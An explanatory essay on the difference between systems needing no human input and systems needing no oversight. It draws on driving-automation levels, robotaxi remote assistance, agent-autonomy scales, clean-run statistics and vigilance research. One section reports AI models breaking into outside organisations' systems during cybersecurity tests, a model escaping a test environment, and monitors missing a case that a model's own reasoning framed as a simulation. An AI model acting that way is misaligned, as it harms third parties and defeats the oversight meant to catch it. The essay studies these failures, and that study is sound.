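# Systems that need no human input and systems that need no human oversight

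## What is the difference between needing no input and needing no oversight?

An automated system can carry out its task without any help from a person and still need a person to watch over it. For example, a car with a hands-free driving feature might steer, brake and accelerate for an hour on an open motorway without needing the driver to touch the wheel or pedals. If the feature counts as partial automation (Level 2 on the scale that the car industry uses), the driver must still watch the road for the whole hour and take over at once if the car drifts towards a barrier or fails to slow for a stopped lorry.

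*Input* is any human action that a system needs to continue its task, such as steering, answering a question or approving a step. An *intervention* is a human action that changes or stops what the system is doing because something is wrong or about to go wrong. *Oversight* is a person's responsibility for noticing the system's failures, together with the means to correct or stop it. *Passive supervision* is oversight in which the person normally just watches and must act only when something goes wrong. The driver on the motorway supervised passively for sixty minutes, without giving input or intervening.

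Whether a system needs human input to act is a separate question from whether it needs a human to watch it. The need for input depends on what the system can do when things go well, while the need for oversight depends on how much harm a failure can do and whether the system detects it early enough to stop safely or call someone. Missing input is easy to notice because the software waits or the car pulls over, and the task stays undone. Missing oversight goes unnoticed until the first failure that a human watcher would have caught.

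All four combinations of answers exist:

| | The system needs human input | The system needs no human input |
|---|---|---|
| **A person must watch** | An AI agent that stops for approval prompts while its user checks its work | A hands-free Level 2 car |
| **No one must watch continuously** | A robotaxi that sends questions to remote staff when it cannot proceed | An airport people mover on an enclosed track |

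An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools on a user's behalf. An approval prompt is the agent's request for permission to take a particular action, and it combines the need for input with the need for oversight. The click is input, because the agent can't continue without it. Reading the proposed action and judging whether it is safe is oversight. A user who clicks "yes" without reading provides input but no oversight. Many agents have an auto-approve setting that lets them act without these prompts. Switching it on moves the agent one cell to the right in the table, because the agent no longer needs the user's input but is just as able to make the mistakes the prompts were meant to catch.

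The people mover example comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard better known as J3016. Shuttles of this kind have run for decades without anyone driving them or supervising the driving. This is possible because their surroundings are simple, with a fixed course and physical barriers that keep everything else off it. A hands-free car on a public motorway uses more advanced technology but still needs a person to supervise it.

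### How SAE J3016 divides driving

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It starts from the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic, which excludes deciding where and when to travel. One part of that work is controlling steering and speed. Another is detecting hazards and responding to them, which includes recognising and classifying whatever is on the road. The standard adds a separate function, fallback, for when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for (its "operational design domain"). Somebody or something must then either drive on or bring the car to a safe stop.

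For the three levels that matter most here, the standard assigns the work as follows:

| | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 2, partial automation** | System | Driver | Driver |
| **Level 3, conditional automation** | System | System | User, on request |
| **Level 4, high automation** | System | System | System |

The line between Level 2 and Level 3 driving automation depends on who watches the road, not on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. A Level 2 system can respond to some hazards but cannot recognise others, so the driver has to watch for those. SAE's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), tells owners of Level 2 cars that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard,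 says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

In one of the standard's examples, a driver gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. Although the driver can't reach any of the controls inside the car, the feature is still Level 2 because the driver is the one watching for obstacles.

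At Level 3 the user may stop monitoring but must remain "receptive". SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can become aware of without having monitored it. In the same way, the Level 3 user waits for a takeover request (the standard's term is "request to intervene"), and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. The user must also respond, even without a request, if a front tyre blows out and the car pulls hard to the left, but need not notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror, since that doesn't affect the system's driving.

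At Level 4, safety no longer depends on a person taking over. A car with a Level 4 motorway feature may sound an alert when the motorway is about to end, but if the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a user who is prompted to drive must do so "in order to maintain safety" at Level 3 and "in order to reach your destination" at Level 4. The Level 4 prompt is therefore only a request for input, and if the user ignores it, the car stops safely before reaching the destination.

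A level has a limit as evidence, though. The manufacturer assigns it, and it expresses the intended design. According to SAE International, no practical test or set of tests could establish a feature's level conclusively. The roles are likewise the ones people are supposed to play: a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep remains, in the standard's vocabulary, the "fallback-ready user". And a prototype that its makers intend as Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, watching and ready to grab it. So a level shows who ought to be watching once the design is finished. It can't show that the car in front of you is already safe without a watcher. (The 2021 text may not be the last word on any of this, as the International Organization for Standardization lists the standard's twin, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation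 systems* (2021), as due for revision.)

### Robotaxis and the people behind them

The rider in a Level 4 robotaxi has no role in its operation. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was going home late from a birthday party when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door of his robotaxi and asked if he was all right. As a passenger, Kasendar had no duty to stay awake, unlike the driver of a Level 2 car.

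The people who do have a role are outside the car. J3016 distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person brakes, steers or accelerates in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person gives the car information or advice when its software cannot manage a situation. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the software does all the driving.

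In *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026), Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, stated that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. They answer specific requests from the car's software, which may use or discard the answer. The post, by a former naval aviator, rejects the comparison some people have made with airline dispatch, because dispatchers actively monitor a flight from start to finish. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the whole fleet were on the road, there would be about 43 cars per agent, far too many for anyone to follow each one closely.

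In a letter of the same date to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the industry, Waymo (2026) said that a request takes on average "a matter of seconds" from the car's question to the agent's reply. Meanwhile, the software stays in control of the driving and keeps checking the suggestion against the scene around the car. If the connection fails, the car can drive on until it finds a place to pull over. A partial exception to the advice-only rule is a US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents and could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

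Others describe this arrangement less precisely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which Waymo says they do not do. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that its remote team "monitors" the fleet, then said in the next sentence that team members are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Not all companies limit their remote staff to giving advice. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which counts as remote driving under J3016.

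If remote staff are not watching, the software has to monitor its own performance, as J3016 assumes it does from Level 3 upwards. This self-monitoring is the weak point of any arrangement in which people supply input only on request. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, said the danger is a car that should have called for help but did not, and "is driving confused without realizing it". Frequent calls, he said, might make a service expensive to run but are not a safety problem.

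In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. The office argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. That is a fair complaint if autonomy means needing no input, but it doesn't address Koopman's point. A count of requests includes only the occasions when the car detected its own difficulty, so a car that called for help ten times a day could be safer than one that never called.

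But a call to remote assistance can also go wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether it was a school bus with active signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash. Unlike Koopman's confused car, this one had asked a sensible question at the right moment. Five weeks later, Waymo told Markey in a letter that its software can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe, but here the software had accepted a wrong answer. Nobody had the job of watching what the car did with that answer. By Waymo's account of the role, the agent's work ends once the agent has supplied an input.

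### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

No scale of autonomy for AI agents has the standing of J3016, but researchers have proposed some. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Its five levels correspond to five roles for the user, and it illustrates them all with the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

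At Level 1 the user is an **operator**, who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At Level 2 the user is a **collaborator**, who shares the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses the data. At Level 3 the user is a **consultant**, who gives feedback and direction while the agent does the planning and the work. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take control directly.

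At Level 4 the user becomes an **approver**. The agent contacts them only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature. The approver can specify beforehand which actions require approval. At Level 5 the user becomes an **observer**, who can neither give input nor alter the agent's course. The agent plans, searches, writes code and delivers a finished report, working around whatever blocks it. The observer can read activity logs, and their only control is an emergency off switch that shuts everything down.

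This top level separates the two questions most sharply. The agent needs no input and has no way to receive any. Yet the user can still monitor it, and Feng and colleagues write that good monitoring tools will be critical for detecting when to use the switch. They also think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, partly because small errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. The observer is in a similar position to the driver in the hands-free car but has worse controls, since a driver who sees a mistake can correct the steering and carry on, while an observer can only end the task.

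Readers who know SAE's levels for cars could easily misread Level 5 of the agent framework. At SAE's top level the user may sleep, while at the agent framework's top level the user is there to observe. The framework lists what the user can do at Level 5 but assigns no duty, so it leaves open whether the user must observe. SAE's standard, J3016, assigns every function to somebody.

### Why one ladder merges two questions

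Scales of this kind go back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, ranging from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it all and deciding whether to tell the human anything. Because each level reduces the human's role, a single scale makes it easy to assume that input and oversight decline together.

Systems often need less input without needing less oversight. Level 2 in J3016 covers both a car whose driver must keep both hands on the wheel and a car whose driver may take them off for an hour. The second car needs much less input, but both drivers have the same duty to watch. J3016 correctly groups the two cars because its boundary follows that duty, but someone who judges by what the driver is doing will place the hands-free car too high. SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking. It also acknowledges that,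 for simplicity, the levels combine who does the driving with the conditions under which they do it, so an airport shuttle on an enclosed track shares Level 4 with a city robotaxi.

Feng and colleagues' ladder of agent autonomy combines input and oversight in its definition of "involvement", which runs from direct control to light supervision, as if acting and watching were amounts of the same thing. One of their examples is an agent that can only use a calculator, runs constantly in the background and has high autonomy because no user supervises it. Suppose an accountant starts reading its logs every morning without ever intervening. The agent's design hasn't changed, so its autonomy should be the same. But light supervision counts as involvement, and if the developers had intended it from the start, the agent would presumably have ranked lower. The definition gives no way to record that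 the agent needs nothing from the accountant even though the accountant is right to check the logs.

Other definitions in the field tend to address only one of the two questions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which concerns only input. The paper also cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent and were unsure of their own role. Unclear terms may not be the only cause of this confusion, but a user who hears only that an agent works without guidance has no reason to think they still have anything to do.

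The same gap appears in the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level. An agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks alone. If its success rate is below a threshold *T*, a user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then with more involvement in each round until the agent reaches *T*. The least involvement needed determines the level, and an agent that reaches *T* alone is Level 5. This is a reasonable way to measure how much input an agent needs. But if *T* is 90 per cent, a Level 5 agent may fail one task in ten. The test does not record how much harm those failures did or whether the agent detected them, and the need for oversight depends on both.

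## Does a long run without interventions show that no one needs to watch?

If a user has watched an AI agent complete 500 tasks and has never had to stop it, the run shows that the agent can carry on without help. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can do without oversight, because the user may have contributed to the good result or missed some failures, and a rare failure may not have had time to appear. The same applies to a driver's year of uneventful motorway trips, and to a company whose test drivers hardly ever touch the wheel.

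### The supervisor is part of the record

When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, each car carried an employee, called a safety monitor, who could stop it. By mid-January 2026 the fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and had 14 crashes, or about one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly all of those miles were driven with a monitor aboard, so the crash rate reflects the software and the monitors together and leaves out any crash that a monitor prevented.

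In March, Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, argued that the monitors were presumably preventing further crashes, so the software's own crash rate was worse than the reported one. This is plausible, but outsiders could not tell how much worse it was. When the fleet had covered about 250,000 miles, TechSpot noted that Tesla had released no figures on how often its monitors stepped in.

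People who step in can also make the record look worse by causing crashes. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and its monitor asked for support. According to Electrek (2026), a remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a monitor behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

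The count of such crashes had reached five by November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla. Tesla reported all five to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and listed its automated system as "verified engaged". In two of the reports, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the driver field, so a reader could learn only from the written description that a person had been driving.

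A supervisor who never intervenes can still affect the record by choosing which tasks the system gets. A user might keep the hardest tasks for themselves, and a driver might use the hands-free feature only in good weather. The clean run then covers only what a careful person handed over, and it may not continue once that person stops choosing.

Developers can partly separate the human's contribution to safety from the machine's by working out what would have happened without the intervention. In tests of self-driving cars, operators record when they took control, and engineers then assess whether the car would otherwise have crashed. But this method only covers cases where someone took control.

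### Interventions that nobody made

If a supervisor misses a failure, the log shows no intervention, just as it would if there had been no failure to catch. The failure goes unrecorded unless the harm is discovered some other way. The next section covers how often people miss rare failures.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns.

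Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three of the incidents the next day. The earliest of these dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

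The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts. The incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until staff came across the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

Before the review, nobody had intervened in the break-ins because nobody knew about them. The three incidents found in July involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 that staff reviewed. Someone who had picked 500 of those runs at random and read them without missing anything would still have had a 98 per cent chance of finding none of the six.

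Software that watches for failures can miss them too. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that check a model's written reasoning after a run failed to flag the case that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A lack of alarms from such monitors would have been no better evidence than a lack of human interventions.

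### How many clean runs are enough?

Even if a supervisor misses nothing and the system really has not failed, a clean run only limits how high the failure rate could be. The limit is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that an agent fails on any one task. Assume that *p* is the same for every task and that a failure on one task makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is then

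(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

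*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The statisticians' rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate after 500 clean tasks at 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, but the record can't rule out 0.6 per cent. At that rate, an agent that performs 20 tasks a day would fail about once every eight working days. The user would need 30,000 clean tasks to bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000.

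The rule requires a run of tasks without failures, but a supervisor's log usually shows only that there were no interventions. If the supervisor catches only 30 per cent of failures and the rest go unrecorded, the chance of an intervention on any task is 0.3*p*, where *p* is the chance of a failure. The upper bound on *p* is then 3/(0.3*n*), or 10/*n*, which is 2 per cent for 500 tasks without an intervention.

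Cars need much longer runs because the failures that matter most are so rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Their benchmark was the death rate on US roads in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Writing *R* for the chance of getting through a mile without a failure and *C* for the level of confidence, they used the formula

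*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ

This is the same calculation as before, with miles in place of tasks. For 95 per cent confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275-million-mile figure depends on its assumptions. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the formula gives about 64 million miles. The benchmark includes motorcycles, which have a much higher death rate, and leaving them out would lengthen the distance. Most importantly, 275 million is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with around 96 fatal crashes, to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent. Injuries and minor crashes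 are more common, so a few million miles could be enough to assess those.

The formula also applies only if every mile is like every other, which is seldom true for long. A software update might introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have shown, and a new city has different roads. Similarly, a user who has seen an agent draft 500 emails without a mistake has learned little about how it will handle its first bank transfer.

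### When is watching worth its cost?

Whether someone should watch depends on how much harm a failure would do and how likely the supervisor is to prevent it, as well as on the failure rate. If *p* is the chance of a failure on a task, *c* the chance that the supervisor catches it in time and *L* the loss that a catch prevents, then watching prevents an average loss of *p* × *c* × *L* per task.

A hypothetical agent fails on one task in 10,000, and its supervisor catches 30 per cent of those failures. The supervisor spends two minutes watching each task, and that time is worth $60 an hour, so watching costs $2 per task.

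| Loss from one failure | Saving per task from watching | Cost of watching | Net result per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1.50 | $2 | Loses $0.50 |
| $500,000 | $15 | $2 | Gains $13 |

The agent's reliability and the supervisor's skill are the same in both rows. Watching saves money when a failure costs more than about $67,000. The calculation does not depend on how often the agent needs input.

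Reversibility affects both *L* and *c*. If a company can recover nine tenths of a $500,000 loss from its backups, only $50,000 is at stake, and there is no longer a case for watching. A supervisor who reviews a payment before it leaves has a chance of catching a mistake, but afterwards can only try to get the money back.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, reach a similar view by separating how much an agent does without human involvement from what it can change. They think an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run with very little human involvement, even under strict rules, because it cannot alter any official record. Another of their example agents can also work without input, but it writes to authoritative records as it carries out every step of filing a contract. They regard this kind of agent as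 the hardest to deploy. They add that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and not on who authorises it. A user's approval, for example, does not make a mistaken payment easier to recover.

In practice nobody knows *p* exactly, so a short clean run can mislead. After 500 clean tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. With a $50,000 loss and the same supervisor, watching could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to $90 per task. If a failure would cost $500,000, watching pays for itself unless the failure rate is below one in 75,000. A user would need 225,000 clean tasks to demonstrate a rate that low, by the rule of three. The catch rate *c* is also uncertain unless somebody tests the supervisor.

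An average also leaves out how badly a loss would hurt and who would bear it. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a $500,000 loss may sensibly spend more than $15 a task to avoid it. And the person who pays for the watching may not be the one who suffers the loss. In the Anthropic incidents, the organisations that were intruded upon had no part in the tests, so a developer who counted only its own losses would have watched too little.

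### The case for removing the watcher

The same arithmetic can favour removing the supervisor. As the failure rate falls, the saving from watching shrinks towards zero while the cost of watching stays the same. A supervisor who seldom notices anything reduces the saving further, and one who intervenes wrongly can turn it into a loss. Suppose the supervisor in the $50,000 example also interrupts one task in 1,000 for no good reason, at a cost of $2,000 each time. These interruptions cost $2 a task on average, more than the $1.50 that watching saves, even before counting the supervisor's pay. In a real case, Tesla's remote operators stepped in and caused a crash.

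Even when failures are serious enough to justify some safeguard, a human watcher may be a poor choice. If each of Anthropic's test runs had lasted ten hours, a person watching at $60 an hour would have cost $600 per run. With one run in 23,500 going wrong, even a perfect watcher would have been worth paying for only if a break-in cost more than about $14 million. Anthropic's list of missed precautions includes checking every route to the internet before the tests began, which would have been far cheaper.

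The best evidence for removing the human from a dangerous task comes from Waymo. The company's published crash comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 with no human driver in the car. Over the same distance in the same cities, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95 per cent fewer. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent lower. Remote assistants responded to requests from the cars during those miles, but by Waymo's account they were not monitoring the driving. The record therefore provides direct evidence about the safety of unmonitored driving, which a record compiled with safety drivers aboard could not.

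This compares a driverless car with a human driver, but the question is whether a driverless car would be safer with someone watching it. It might be, but a watcher would have little left to prevent. Putting a person in every car for those 271.3 million miles would have cost about $650 million, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour and a cost of $60 an hour. At best, these watchers would have prevented three serious crashes and fewer than 200 with lesser injuries.

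Waymo lists many of the comparison's limits. The human benchmark leaves out motorways, none of the cities gets much snow, and the injury figure includes an adjustment for human crashes not reported to the police. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still do worse than an alert, sober driver. Quartz adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

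Other researchers have found large reductions too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a reduction of 68 per cent. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, against 4.06 for human drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles made a comparison with the latest generation of human-driven cars, to address the objection that new cars of any kind are safer than old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that claims for bodily injury were 90 per cent lower even in that comparison.

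The evidence that Waymo's cars seriously injure fewer people is strong, but a separate claim about deaths would need many more miles. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that threshold applies to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The threshold also comes from the death rate on all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive on city streets.

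Timing is also a problem, because Waymo could collect driverless miles only after it had removed the drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show beforehand that the cars were safe, and that developers would need other methods. Waymo says that it decides whether a software version is "safe enough" through a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, and later checks that decision against the crash comparison. So the crash figures can justify keeping drivers out, but Waymo had to base its original decision to remove them on other evidence.

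### Tesla withdraws its monitors

Tesla's cars have driven far fewer miles without a monitor, and the company removed its monitors gradually. After tests in December 2025, it began offering rides without monitors in "a few" Austin cars in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In March, Electrek reported that only one such car was operating at a time, in a small part of the city. Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August.

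On 3 September Tesla announced more than one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It made the announcement at an event for the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, which began carrying passengers in Austin that day. The next day NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

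People disagree about what Tesla's safety figures show, partly because the figures often compare different things. Tesla executives have claimed that Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software for private cars, is up to ten times safer than a human driver. In June 2026, Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* described a Reuters investigation of the claim. Reuters found that Tesla had counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed for its own cars, but all crashes, including minor ones, for other cars. Tesla had also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the claim.

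Even with both errors corrected, the crash figures would not show that FSD can drive safely without a supervisor. The drivers of these private cars are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figures leave out any crashes the drivers prevented.

Some of the figures that critics use have similar problems. Fortune compared the robotaxis' 57,000 miles per crash with Tesla's estimate that a human driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crash four times as often. But robotaxi companies must report to NHTSA any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, however slight, and Tesla's estimate for human drivers may not count collisions that minor.

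The driverless record can also be read in more than one way. Motorhead counted 24 crashes without a monitor through September 2026, compared with 19 while monitors were aboard, and argued that robotaxi crashes had grown faster than mileage. But the mileage figures suggest that driverless crashes became less frequent per mile. Nine happened by the end of July, when the cars had covered about 380,000 miles, or one crash every 42,000 miles. The other 15 happened in August and September. Based on Motorhead's total of nearly two million miles, the cars drove about 1.6 million miles in those two months, or one crash every 107,000 miles.

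The numbers are small, and the mileage figures and crash reports don't cover exactly the same dates. Still, they give no sign that crashes per mile rose when the monitors left. They also can't show that the monitors had been useless, because Tesla was changing its software and service areas at the same time, and a remote operator was driving in some of the crashes.

The Cybercab had been in eight crashes by 19 November, about two months after its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Unless we also know how many miles those cars had driven and how serious the crashes were, that count is no better evidence against the Cybercab than a million unsupervised miles are for it.

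## Can people keep watching a system that rarely needs them?

The savings calculated above depend on a supervisor catching 30 per cent of failures. Researchers have measured catch rates since the 1940s, first among military watchkeepers and more recently among drivers and users of AI agents. People watch well for short periods and when failures are frequent or obvious. They miss many failures that are rare and come without warning, sometimes while looking straight at the hazard.

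### The clock test and the vigilance decrement

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. His laboratory version of the job used a clock hand that moved one step each second but jumped two steps about 12 times in half an hour. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, people usually watched for two hours and only had to press a button when they saw a double jump.

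Mackworth reported in 1948 that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them as time went on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes the effect as robust after the first half-hour.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Watchers might become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or they might start to want more evidence before pressing the button. Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Klein and Feltmate also discuss a simpler possibility, that watchers doze, look away or daydream for a while. During these lapses they report neither real signals nor imaginary ones, so in the data they resemble people who have become both less perceptive and more cautious.

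Few jobs are as empty as watching a clock, but hazard detection also declined during a 40-minute drive in a simulated Level 2 car.

In 1983 another psychologist, Lisanne Bainbridge, explained in "Ironies of Automation" why better automation could make the watcher's job harder. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't, so operators get little practice but have to take over when the work is most difficult. The paper discusses industrial control rooms and doesn't report an experiment, but later researchers tested parts of its argument.

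### Automation complacency

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether people stop checking automation when its performance never changes. In a desktop flight simulation, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. The software corrected most of the faults, and the participants had ten seconds to catch each of the others. They knew the software was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for anything it missed.

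For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between the two rates. After the fourth block, people with variable software were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with constant software stayed low. To the researchers' surprise, people whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block did not catch a significantly higher share of them than people whose software missed two.

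The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had used constant software improved but still did worse than the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two such experiments, with 40 participants in all. The gap between automation with constant reliability and automation with variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind.

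In these experiments, automation complacency therefore depended on how people divided their attention between tasks. A Level 2 driver is supposed to have only one task, but can easily add a second by picking up a phone. The experiments can't show how people behave with far better automation, because even the more reliable version failed every five minutes.

### Rare hazards are easier to miss

Rarity makes people miss more targets, even in short tasks. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

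Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, looked for the same effect in driving. They showed people dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. For a first group of 16 people, 50 per cent of clips contained a hazard in one session and 4 per cent in another. For a later group of 32, the rates were 10 and 1 per cent.

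| Clips containing a hazard | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 36.6% |
| 4% | 39.7% |
| 1% | 56.9% |

The last figure is the least certain, since each person saw only five hazards in that session.

The experiment also helps to explain the misses. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can distinguish hazards from harmless scenes (sensitivity, *d*′) from how much evidence they want before reporting one (the criterion, *c*). If *H* is the share of hazards reported, *F* the share of harmless clips wrongly reported as hazards, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

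*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

When hazards fell from 50 to 4 per cent of clips, false alarms also fell, from 8.6 to 1.4 per cent. People could still tell a hazard from a harmless scene, as sensitivity did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53). But they had become much more reluctant to say that they saw a hazard, as shown by the rise in the criterion from 0.24 to 0.99.

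Much of that reluctance seems to be learned. In the sessions above, people were told after each clip whether they had answered correctly. Another group, which got no such feedback, missed 26.6 per cent of rare hazards and 23.6 per cent of common ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers give themselves similar feedback whenever they realise that they didn't need to brake. A driver whose car has handled a thousand slow lorries without help has had a lot of this feedback.

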